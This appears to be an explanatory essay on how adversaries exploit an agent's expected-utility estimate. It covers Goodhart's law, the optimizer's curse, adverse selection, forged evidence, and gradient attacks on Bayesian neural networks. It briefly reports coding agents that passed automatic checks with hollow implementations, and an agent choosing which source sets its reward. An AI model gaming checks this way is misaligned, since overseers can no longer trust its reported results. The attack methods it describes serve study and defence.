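# How other agents exploit a known expected-utility estimate, and why averaging over uncertainty does not stop them

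## What is an expected-utility value estimate, and who would attack it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome is. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. An agent may also be unsure about the utilities themselves, because it has only partial evidence about what is valuable. It can then hold several hypotheses about value, give each a probability, and act on the average. That average is a value estimate, and other agents may know it or be able to query it. A seller, a rival or a saboteur can then look for an option, an input or a piece of evidence that pushes the estimate higher than it should be.

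### Averaging over two hypotheses

Take a program that buys a washing machine for a household. It holds two hypotheses: the household cares mainly about running costs, or it cares mainly about how long the machine lasts. Before any evidence comes in, the program gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. These starting probabilities are its prior. It then learns that the household once picked the cheaper-to-run of two lamps. Such a choice has a probability of 70% if running costs matter most and 30% if long life does. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to one. The outcome, 70% for running costs and 30% for long life, is the posterior. Three machines are for sale:

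| Machine | Utility if running costs matter most | Utility if long life matters most | Average, weighted 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| All-round | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Sturdy | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |

The program buys the all-round machine, although that machine comes top under neither hypothesis. In symbols, the program computes

m(x) = E[U(x) | D],

where x is an option, U(x) is its uncertain utility, D is the agent's data, and E[ · | D] is the average over hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. Statisticians call m(x) the posterior mean of utility.

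Designs of this kind are well established. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir showed how to combine prior knowledge with an expert's observed actions into a probability distribution over reward functions, which play the part of utility for a learning agent. According to LessWrong's entry on *value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent start with a pool of possible utility functions and weigh each by its probability given what the agent has seen.

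In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) write the average as a sum of reward functions, each multiplied by its probability. That sum is itself a reward function, so the agent's choices follow a single score however many hypotheses it holds, and an attacker who knows the weights can work out where effort will raise that score most. For the washing-machine program, one extra point under the running-cost hypothesis adds 0.7 to the estimate, and one under the long-life hypothesis adds 0.3.

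Developers of most AI systems in use train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score a system's answers, rather than giving the system an explicit list of hypotheses about value. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates the true objective, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward that developers build from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. Problems arise wherever the proxy ranks two answers differently from the true objective. A reward model's score plays the same role as m(x) because it determines what the system prefers, though it is usually not a posterior mean in the strict sense.

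### Goodhart's law and its four types

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a rule requiring banks to hold 3% capital reserves, defined in one particular way. Accountants then arrange the balance sheet to meet the definition, and the figure becomes a much poorer guide to the bank's stability.

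Several different things can go wrong under that one name. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, restated them more formally. Height as a proxy for skill at basketball illustrates all four:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
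- Extremal: at extreme values the old relationship breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. A team in high heels is taller and plays no better.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals causes the collapse, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites the list as the standard breakdown, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies it to coding agents. The latter classifies 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations as extremal because they satisfied only the automatic check. It defines the regressional type slightly differently from Manheim and Garrabrant, as a correlation that weakens under hard optimisation, whereas they require only ordinary noise.

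### How another agent turns a proxy to its own use

Garrabrant's model of the adversarial type has three quantities: a true goal V, a proxy U that somebody optimises in place of V, and another agent's goal W. For the washing-machine program, U is the proxy m(x) and V is what the household really values. V and W draw on the same limited resources, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. The other agent knows that U decides what happens, so it has an incentive to make the options with high U also have high W. Once it succeeds, high U no longer goes with high V, and optimising U harder produces more W.

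Two of these steps matter most. First, V and W conflict because of scarcity, and where the two goals coincide, the other agent's knowledge poses no threat. Second, the other agent needs to corrupt the proxy only for the few options ranked highest, since those are the ones that get chosen. This is much easier than corrupting the proxy everywhere.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a version with equations. A regulator has a goal G_R but can see only the metric M_R = G_R + X, where X is noise centred on zero. The other agent has a goal G_A. After seeing which metric the regulator uses, it selects states by a metric of its own, M_A = G_A · X. Across all states, M_A has no correlation with G_A, so an observer who checked M_A beforehand would see no sign that selecting for it serves the agent's goal. But M_A is high both when G_A and X are large and positive and when both are strongly negative. When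 the regulator then keeps only the states with a high M_R, it tends to remove those where X is negative, and many of the states that remain have a high G_A.

The same paper distinguishes a group of cases it calls cobra effects, after a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In these cases, the regulator creates the other agent's motive by paying for the metric, whereas in the equations above the agent already had a motive.

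*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial type is very broad, and that it refers to agents while the regressional and extremal types refer to statistics. David Manheim concedes much of this in the discussion. He replies that any failure involving several agents could also happen to a single agent, and that the multi-agent cases differ only in their cause, which is either conflicting goals or poor coordination. That seems the right way to read the taxonomy, because an adversary exploits noise, extreme values and causal shortcuts that were already there.

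### What the adversary controls, knows and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker can change, what it knows and what it wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes or chooses an input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it. In a poisoning attack, it adds, alters or removes training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. An attacker with white-box access knows the system's inner workings, one with black-box access sees only the outputs, and grey-box access falls in between. Limiting an attacker to black-box access gives little protection, because NIST reports that recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

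An adversary may also present the agent with a whole plan or offer. Manheim's *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* describes opponents who look for situations that their victim models badly, as chess engines do when they pick the other player's weakest openings. The post treats false evidence, such as fake reviews in a rating system, as a separate problem.

| What the adversary controls | What it knows | What it wants | Example |
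|---|---|---|---|
| An input at the time of use (evasion) | Anything from the full model to its answers to queries | A particular wrong score or label | Stickers on a road sign that cause a vision system to misread it |
| A plan or offer | What the agent scores highly, or where its picture of the situation is poor | Acceptance on terms that serve the adversary | A chess engine's choice of opening |
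| Part of the data D (poisoning) | How the agent learns from data, perhaps little about the finished model | A lasting tilt in later estimates, or an error in a few chosen cases | False reviews in a rating system |

The washing-machine program can be attacked through both the machines it is offered and the data it learns from. A manufacturer that knows how the program scores machines could build one that is cheap to run and slow to wear out, and save money by omitting a safety cut-off that neither hypothesis takes into account. If the machine scores 9 under both hypotheses, then m(x) = 9 whatever their weights, well above the 7.3 of the all-round machine. Or suppose the maker of the thrifty machine adds a forged lamp purchase to the household's records, identical in kind to the real one. The posterior for running costs rises from 70% to about 84%. The thrifty machine now scores 8.4 and the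 all-round machine 7.2, so the program buys the thrifty machine instead.

### The agent's own search

An agent's errors in estimating value can mislead it even when no one is trying to exploit them. Arbital describes an agent that searches for the highest score and so tends to choose an option whose score is too high. In its example, five actions have a true value of 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a typical error of 2. Five others have a true value of −20 each, with a typical error of 100. An agent that picks the highest raw estimate, without using a prior to moderate extreme estimates, will choose one of the bad actions about nine times in ten.

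Optimizing a proxy can do damage even when the proxy contains no noise. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* models a proxy that covers only some of the features that matter, in a world with limited resources. Maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level. If real value is happiness plus beauty and the proxy counts only happiness, a world that starts with a total of 6 ends at about 4.25. A world that starts at 4 ends slightly higher, so the damage depends on how much there was to lose. Neth's model leaves out strategic interaction, but the washing-machine manufacturer produces the same result because the score leaves out the safety cut-off.

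An agent can also bias its own data. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, and reward is easier to get in banking. A child who knows this can choose a reward function by choosing which parent to ask. A poisoner produces a similar result from outside by changing the answers.

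*The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019) argues that adversarial examples, meaning inputs that somebody searches out because a model misjudges them, are only loosely like Goodhart's law. An attacker is trying to cause an error, whereas an AI system that optimises a proxy is trying to get a high score, and any error is incidental. The post adds that a model with any errors is in principle open to attack. Suppose one model is 99% accurate and another is 99.9% accurate, with unrelated mistakes. Where they disagree, the better model is right about ten times in eleven, so its owner can find the weaker one's mistakes by searching for disagreements. A model would have to be perfect to be safe against that, but an agent that only has to choose well can often fall back on an option it already knows to be good. The post holds that an agent will rarely be limited to two options, one of them picked because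 the agent misjudges it.

This leaves out too much to be a general account of Goodhart's law. The banks in the reserve example had a strong incentive to defeat the measure, and the adversarial type consists of such cases. The weak points are also the same whoever finds them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes the literature's shared finding as that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. And where sellers, rivals or forgers write the list of options, the agent should expect planted options.

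John_Maxwell is right, however, that the agent's designers can restrain its own search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent which maximises an expected proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the proxy is specified in astronomical detail. It also proves that with tight enough limits on the agent's capability, some crude proxy still does better than the status quo. Neither result involves an outside adversary. A limited agent that only picks the best item from a short list does hardly any searching, but it is still exposed if a far more capable adversary drew up the list.

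## What does averaging guarantee, and when does another agent's choice break it?

An agent that acts on a correct posterior mean receives, on average, the value it expected. This holds however the option is picked, even by an adversary, as long as the choice uses only information the agent has already taken into account. The guarantee can fail when the adversary knows more than the agent, when the agent's model is wrong, or when the adversary has written some of the agent's data.

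### The guarantee

Suppose an agent has data D and follows some rule for picking an option. The rule may involve chance, such as a coin toss, provided the toss carries no information about the utilities. Call the result of the toss R and the chosen option X. The guarantee is

E[U(X)] = E[m(X)].

Over many decisions, the true value of the chosen options averages out to the agent's estimates of them. The derivation takes three steps:

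1. Fix the data and the toss. The rule now picks one particular option, x.
2. The expected utility of x, given the data and the toss, is E[U(x) | D, R]. The toss carries no information about utility, so this equals E[U(x) | D], which is m(x) by definition.
3. The two quantities agree for every combination of data and toss, so they still agree after averaging over all the combinations.

The argument holds whether a rule picks the highest estimate or the lowest. The *AISC team report*, written by a team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, derives the result for the highest estimate. It concludes that "Bayes beats Goodhart" in the sense that maximising a correct posterior mean does not make it a worse guide to true utility.

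For the guarantee to hold, m(x) must be the real conditional average. That requires a prior that matches how often each kind of situation turns up, and a correct account of how the data arise. *The E-Posterior* (2023) describes a subjective version of the guarantee. If the prior truly expresses the agent's initial beliefs, the agent's assessment of any decision rule is correct by those beliefs. This makes the agent consistent, but does not protect it if the world differs from those beliefs.

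### The optimizer's curse

Raw estimates have no such guarantee, even when each one is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision-makers who rank options by imperfect estimates and take the top one. In their example, reproduced on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the average disappointment rises to about twice the standard deviation of the error.

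Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence, combining it with a prior, and ranking the options by their posterior means. Suppose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the estimates is then error, so Bayes' rule halves each estimate. The highest of three raw estimates averages 1.20, but the option it describes is worth only 0.60 on average. That option's posterior mean also averages 0.60, so its value no longer falls short of the estimate on average.

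The curse mainly makes forecasts too optimistic. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the decision-maker may be choosing perfectly well and only forecasting too high. The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

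AI developers now face the same problem when systems select their own improvements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses language-model systems that measure several candidate changes and keep the best. Suppose a change does harm of size e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. If the system accepts the change only when it measures as an improvement, the accepted measurements are too high by about 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half of e. The acceptance rule produces this bias without any adversary.

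Posterior means remove the curse only if the agent uses all the data that influenced the choice. In *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, Lu and Deng (2016) consider ten treatments with similar true effects and independent errors. The best treatment scores 3.25. Given that score alone, the posterior mean is 0.65. Accounting for the fact that it was the highest of ten lowers the posterior mean to 0.40. An analyst who conditions on all ten scores needs no further correction, because those scores already show which one was highest.

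The guarantee is also an average over the situations the prior describes. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves that selection requires no adjustment when true effects and data are both random draws from the assumed joint distribution. An adjustment is needed when the true effect stays fixed and only the data vary. In the example with halved estimates, suppose all three options are worth zero. The highest posterior mean still averages 0.42, so the agent is disappointed on average, but situations with better options make up for it. An adversary who can choose which situation the agent faces can prevent this. The washing-machine manufacturer did so by designing a product for the scoring rule, so the machines on offer no longer resembled the ones the prior described.

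### An adversary with no extra knowledge

The derivation holds even if an adversary with goals completely opposed to the agent's picks the option, provided the adversary has only D, the agent's prior and a coin. Its choice is then a function of D and R, so the same three steps apply. However it chooses, the options it picks are worth m(x) on average.

Such an adversary can still do some harm by holding back an option with an estimate of 10 and showing only options with an estimate of 6, or by favouring gambles with a wide spread of outcomes. In the first case the agent expects 6 and gets 6 on average, so it loses an opportunity but is not deceived.

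An adversary therefore cannot deceive a correct Bayesian agent just by knowing its estimate. The function m(x) depends only on the prior and D, so knowing all its values tells an adversary nothing about U that the agent does not already know. Publishing the estimate becomes dangerous when the adversary also has private information or control over the data, or when the model is flawed.

Better computation can serve as private information. Suppose a contract pays 100 if a large number has an even number of prime factors. The agent can read the number but cannot factor it, so it values the contract at 50. A seller who has factored the number can choose to offer the contract only when it will pay nothing. Both sides have the same data, but the agent loses 50 whenever it buys at that price.

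### The worst of a hundred offers

Suppose there are 100 independent offers, and for each one the agent's uncertainty about the true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. These beliefs are correct, so an offer picked at random is worth 10 on average. Now an adversary who can see the true values presents the worst one. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the agent receives about

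10 − 2.51 × 4 ≈ 0.

The estimate of 10 was correct for every offer on the list, and all of the loss comes from the selection.

The loss is always the standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends on how many offers there are. With the multipliers in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the average value the agent receives is:

| Offers the adversary can choose from | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 4 | Standard deviation 8 |
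|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.8 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.0 | −10.1 |
| 200 | 4.5 | −1.0 | −12.0 |

Doubling the standard deviation doubles the loss, while going from 100 offers to 200 adds only about a tenth to it. The multiplier on the standard deviation is at most the square root of 2 ln n, where n is the number of offers, so it stays below 5.3 even with a million offers. An agent can therefore limit its exposure more by reducing its uncertainty than by shortening the list, unless the list is very short. These figures assume a normal distribution. If extreme values are more common than that distribution implies, a long list can be much more dangerous.

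Correlation between the offers' true values reduces the loss, because choosing among the offers does not let the adversary exploit uncertainty that affects them all equally. If any two true values have a correlation of 0.75, the uncertainty specific to each offer has half the total standard deviation, and the agent receives about 5.

Few real adversaries see the truth exactly or want the worst outcome for its own sake. A seller usually presents whichever offer is best for the seller. Suppose the seller's gain and the agent's utility are jointly normal across the offers, with a correlation of −0.5. Choosing the offer with the largest gain lowers the agent's utility by half as much as deliberate sabotage would, so the agent again receives about 5. With a correlation of zero it receives the 10 it expected, and with a positive correlation it receives more. The correlation quantifies the conflict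 of goals in Garrabrant's model.

### Conditioning on the offer

The remedy in principle is to treat the offer itself as evidence. Instead of m(x), the agent should compute

E[U(x) | D, somebody offered x].

If the agent knows that an informed saboteur picked the worst of the 100 offers, this comes to about zero, and it should refuse whenever it has a better alternative. The guarantee then holds again, because the agent's calculation includes the event that misled it.

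The agent may not know who made the offer. Let p be the probability that it came from the saboteur, and suppose an honest source would have picked at random. All 100 offers look alike to the agent, so seeing which one it received does not change p. The offer's expected value is about 10 × (1 − p). If the agent could get 5 elsewhere, it should accept when p is below one half and refuse when p is above it.

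This correction can reverse a decision even when the agent learns nothing new about the option's features. It also means that the right estimate for an option can depend on how the agent came across it, so one fixed score per option is not enough.

### Used cars

The list of 100 offers stayed the same whatever the agent did. In a market, the price a buyer will pay affects which goods sellers offer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives an example of used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. Owners know their own cars' quality, but buyers know only the average.

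The average car has quality 1 and is worth 1.5 to a buyer. If a buyer offers 1.5, only owners who value their cars at less than 1.5 will sell, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.75 and are worth 1.125 to the buyer. If the buyer lowers the price to 1.125, more owners of good cars withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth about 0.84. At any price p up to 2, the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to the buyer. The buyer therefore loses a quarter of the price on average, and once buyers understand this, no trade takes place.

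Economists call this adverse selection. The terms offered attract the people whose acceptance is worst for the other side. This can happen without anyone lying or wishing the buyer harm. Akerlof applies the same reasoning to health insurance. A higher premium discourages healthy applicants and leaves the insurer with sicker ones, so raising the premium may never cover the cost of claims.

Conditioning on the offer protects Akerlof's buyers from overpaying, but both sides still lose the gains from trade. If neither side knew the quality of individual cars, they could trade at any price between 1 and 1.5 and gain a combined half unit of utility per car. The sellers' private knowledge eliminates that gain even though the buyers reason correctly. Akerlof notes that merchants who can identify good cars and guarantee their quality could earn up to the whole difference between the two sides' valuations.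 For an agent facing informed sellers, inspection may therefore be worth much more than a more cautious estimate.

### The market maker

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, analysed a specialist, or market maker, that announces the prices at which it will buy and sell a share. Customers arrive one at a time, and some of them know more about the share than the specialist does. The specialist cannot tell which ones, so it has to trade with them too.

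A share will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. One customer in five knows which. Of the rest, half buy and half sell, for reasons unrelated to its value. A specialist who quotes the mean value, 50, for both buying and selling breaks even on average with these uninformed customers. Informed customers buy when the share is worth 100 and sell when it is worth 0, so the specialist loses 50 on each of their trades. Since they make 20% of the trades, the average loss is 10 per trade.

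To avoid this, the specialist sets a selling price A at which gains and losses balance. An informed customer buys with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, costing the specialist 100 − A. An uninformed customer buys with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, earning the specialist A − 50. Setting 0.1 × (100 − A) equal to 0.4 × (A − 50) gives A = 60. The same calculation for the specialist's purchases gives a buying price of 40.

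These prices are posterior means. Among customers who want to buy, 60% come when the share is worth 100, so the share's expected value given that somebody wants to buy it is 60. Glosten and Milgrom likewise describe the selling price as what the specialist will believe the share is worth after making the sale. The specialist decides beforehand how to interpret each possible request, so it has no reason to regret a trade afterwards.

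Each trade also reveals some of what the informed customers know. After one purchase, the specialist's estimate rises from 50 to 60, and the next prices are 50 and about 69. Glosten and Milgrom prove that, under fairly balanced trading, the expectations of the specialist and the arriving traders converge. An adversary that deals repeatedly with an agent that learns this way gradually loses its advantage, but this gradual loss doesn't hinder an adversary that needs to succeed only once.

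Each uninformed customer pays 10 more than the share is worth on average, or receives 10 less, and these losses exactly fund the informed customers' profits. If there are too many informed customers, or they know too much, the others may refuse to trade on the terms offered. Glosten and Milgrom show that the market can then close, as Akerlof's does.

They also note that the informed traders might have no secret information and simply be better at processing public information. The specialist's defence works just as well in that case, because it depends only on how customers' choices relate to the truth. But the specialist has to know that relationship. If 40% of customers are informed and it still quotes 40 and 60, it loses 10 per trade, the same as it lost by quoting the mean when 20% were informed.

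### When the agent's model is wrong

An adversary can also do damage without seeing any true values if the agent's m(x) is not the real posterior mean. Suppose an agent halves every measured value because it believes that true values and measurement errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. For a few options, the error actually has a standard deviation of 3, so the agent should divide their measured values by ten. If one of these options measures 6, the agent estimates its value at 3, but hard-to-measure options with that measurement are worth 0.6 on average. An adversary who knows which options are hard to measure can put this one forward with no other information about its value.

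Good average accuracy offers little protection when an adversary chooses the option. If an agent overestimates ten out of 10,000 options by 50 points each and gets the rest right, a randomly chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.05 points. An adversary who can find one of the ten can cause a shortfall of 50. Access to the agent's estimates helps with finding one, because the adversary can search for options where they disagree with a better model, as John_Maxwell described.

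The AISC team explains that such gaps are hard to avoid because specifying a prior is difficult and exact updating usually takes too much computation, so an agent works with an estimated belief distribution. When it maximises expected utility under the estimated beliefs, it is maximising a proxy for expected utility under the ideal ones, and Goodhart's law applies to this proxy too. The agent could add a further distribution over its possible mistakes, but that distribution would also be an approximation. The team doubts that extra levels help, reasoning that an agent that could improve its beliefs this way must have formed them poorly.

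In one of the team's simulations, each option's proxy score contains an error whose typical size varies between options. A very high score therefore probably contains a large error, so the expected true value peaks at moderate scores and falls back towards the prior mean at extreme ones. An agent that correctly models this variation will pass over the highest scores, but an agent that assumes the same typical error everywhere will choose them. To exploit the second agent, an adversary only needs to supply options with extreme scores.

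The team had set out to study soft optimisation, meaning methods that stop short of taking the highest-scoring option. The best-known example is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a set of actions. This limits how much the agent's own search exploits errors in its estimate. It helps much less when an adversary supplies the set, because the top fraction then consists of offers the adversary planted. The report leaves testing soft optimisation empirically to future work.

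Finally, an adversary may write part of D, as the maker of the thrifty washing machine did by forging a lamp purchase. The program applied Bayes' rule correctly, but with a false assumption about where its records came from. It would have stayed with the all-round machine if it had assigned a probability of more than about 71% to the second purchase being forged, and had assumed that a forger would add such a record regardless of what the household valued.

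## Can an input fool an average over many models, and does the uncertainty give a warning?

An adversary can fool an average over many models by changing the input, even if nobody has tampered with the data. The average m(x) is still a single score, so an adversary can search for inputs that raise it. When the models make different mistakes, averaging can cancel them out, and the models' disagreement can serve as a warning. Both effects help much more with inputs that are odd by accident than with inputs that somebody has searched for.

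### Ten thousand small changes

Suppose an agent scores an option from 10,000 measurements, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Every model in its posterior multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. The average of such scores is another score of the same kind, and its weights are the averages of the models' weights. Let these average weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and let the adversary shift each measurement by at most 0.05. The adversary raises the measurements with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every shift pushes the score up. The total change is

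10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

If all the weights have the same size and the adversary chooses the direction of each shift at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.05.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument for a single linear model. The effect on the output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input shifts any further. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) derives the corresponding result for a posterior mean, which can change by at most the shift permitted per input multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the average weights.

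Averaging helps somewhat. Suppose every average weight has a size of 0.01, and the individual models' weights vary around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. An adversary who attacks one model drawn from the posterior can raise that model's score by about 12.6. The same shifts raise the average by only about 1.3, because many of them exploit peculiarities of that one model. But an adversary who attacks the average directly can still raise it by the full 5. Each model's score then also rises by 5, give or take about 0.15. Because the total change varies so little between models, even though their individual weights vary widely, the spread in that change gives almost no warning.

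A change of 5 in the estimate is an error only if the option's real utility has not changed by as much. If the agent's beliefs about the weights were correct, the altered option would be better by 5 on average, as the guarantee for correct posterior means implies. With photographs, people can see that slight changes in brightness leave the subject the same. The attacker exploits this knowledge, which the models lack.

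The linear case shows that an average can be vulnerable without any complicated structure, but it doesn't fully explain attacks on deep neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions.

### An argument that averaging protects neural networks

Ordinary training gives a neural network one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over many sets and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that this averaging can defeat a common family of attacks. These attacks compute the gradient, which shows how the network's error responds to a slight change in each pixel, then shift the pixels to increase the error.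 The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total shift within a limit.

Their theorem concerns an idealised limit in which the networks are extremely large and fully trained on unlimited data, and the prior favours no particular weights. Real images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, and the proof treats them as a smooth surface within that larger space. It then runs as follows:

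1. Every fully trained network is free of error everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface therefore changes nothing, and any gradient must point away from it.
2. For almost any point under attack, each network has a counterpart that gives the same answers on the surface but has the opposite gradient at that point.
3. The two networks fit the data equally well and the prior favours neither, so they have equal posterior weight and their gradients cancel.

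In one example, the models take two inputs, a and b, and b is always zero in the training data. The data therefore cannot distinguish a model that computes a + 3b from one that computes a − 3b. Setting b to 0.5 raises one score by 1.5 and lowers the other by 1.5, so their average doesn't change. The gap between the two scores grows from 0 to 3, so the disagreement does give a warning here.

The theorem shows that the gradient an attacker would follow vanishes in the limit, but it does not rule out harmful inputs nearby, and an attacker could look for them in other ways. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never reach this limit and that there is no rigorous way to tell how close a given network comes. They also point out that the FGSM attack uses only the gradient's sign, so even a tiny gradient could guide it.

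Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They sampled networks from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method whose samples approach the exact posterior the longer it runs. Accuracy was 97% on 500 images when PGD, a gradient-based attack, shifted each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy to 85%. The researchers took the greater damage from random shifts as a sign that the gradients had vanished, but the attack could also have been faulty, since a working search for damaging shifts should do at least as well as chance.

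### Errors in the tests

The attack was indeed faulty. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found several problems in the published code. The code averaged the gradients of the separate networks' errors instead of computing the gradient of the averaged prediction's error. Very large raw scores caused numerical overflow, so for many images the computed gradient was exactly zero. The code also applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities, and applying it again to ten probabilities turns complete certainty about one digit into a probability of 23%, which flattens the error and weakens the attack.

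With these faults corrected, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network's accuracy under PGD was 2.19%. The re-test also allowed shifts of 0.3 instead of 0.1, which accounts for part of the drop from 97%. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller shifts on their own networks. Accuracy varied considerably with the training settings, but they found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. They dispute the experimental evidence for robustness in real networks, but not the theorem.

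They then trained networks and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. The attacker had full white-box access, including samples from the posterior:

| Images and largest shift | Type of network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.26% | 0.57% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.34% | 1.10% |
| FashionMNIST clothing, 0.1 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 92.33% | 6.73% |
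| FashionMNIST clothing, 0.1 | Ordinary | 92.27% | 8.02% |
| CIFAR-10 objects, 8/255 | Approximate Bayesian | 93.48% | 5.18% |
| CIFAR-10 objects, 8/255 | Ordinary | 93.46% | 4.74% |

Each collection has ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and every network in the table did worse than that under attack. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks had only about 100,000 weights. Larger ones would need a supercomputer to train, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether those would be robust. That question matters for the theorem, which is about very large networks. Still, there is now no good experimental evidence that Bayesian averaging stops a competent attacker.

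A test can also make a defense look stronger than it is if the attack targets a different model from the one being tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested Bayesian networks on images altered to fool an ordinary network. On German traffic signs, PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 2.4%, while the Bayesian networks stayed between 73% and 79%. On satellite images of aircraft, the Bayesian networks fell to between 21% and 28%. In the linear example, shifts designed for one model moved the average by 1.3 instead of 5. Results like those for the traffic signs are relevant if the adversary has to work from a substitute model, but they are weak evidence about an adversary who can attack the average itself.

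*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still measures robustness with a weak attack that doesn't target the average. It applies FGSM separately to each of 100 sampled networks and combines the outcomes.

### A winery that misreports its measurements

Most of these experiments concern labels on images, whereas a value estimate is an expected utility. Arce and colleagues show how to attack any quantity of the form

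E[g(x, y) | x, D],

where x is the input, y is the unknown outcome and g is a function of both. If g is a utility function, the quantity is an expected utility. The attacker first chooses a target value. It then draws possible outcomes from the model, estimates the current expectation and its gradient, and moves x a little way towards the target. If x leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point and continues. The attacker never needs an exact formula for the posterior, because samples are enough.

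In the main example, a winery reports eleven chemical measurements of a wine to a rating agency. The agency uses a small Bayesian neural network to predict the wine's quality y, and values a bottle at exp(y²/100) minus its production cost. With honest measurements, the expected value is about 1.4. The winery searches for slightly different measurements that would raise the expected value to 3. It succeeds when it can move the measurements a total distance of 0.5 from their true values, measured on a common scale.

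The agency could have noticed that something was wrong. The qualities in the data run from 3 to 8, and even a wine of quality 8 is worth only about 1.9 before costs, so an expected value of 3 is possible only if the model gives substantial probability to qualities that no wine in the data has reached. Capping the predicted quality at 8 would keep the estimate from rising above about 1.9, but that is still well over 1.4. In a milder attack for which Arce and colleagues list the changes, one measurement goes from 0.006 to −0.127. A check for impossible readings might catch this, but the winery could respond by restricting its search to plausible ones. The network had only three hidden neurons, so the example shows that an expected utility can be attacked, but not how much effort it would take to attack a large system. Wineries with only partial knowledge of the agency's model did less well,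 though several still came fairly close to the target.

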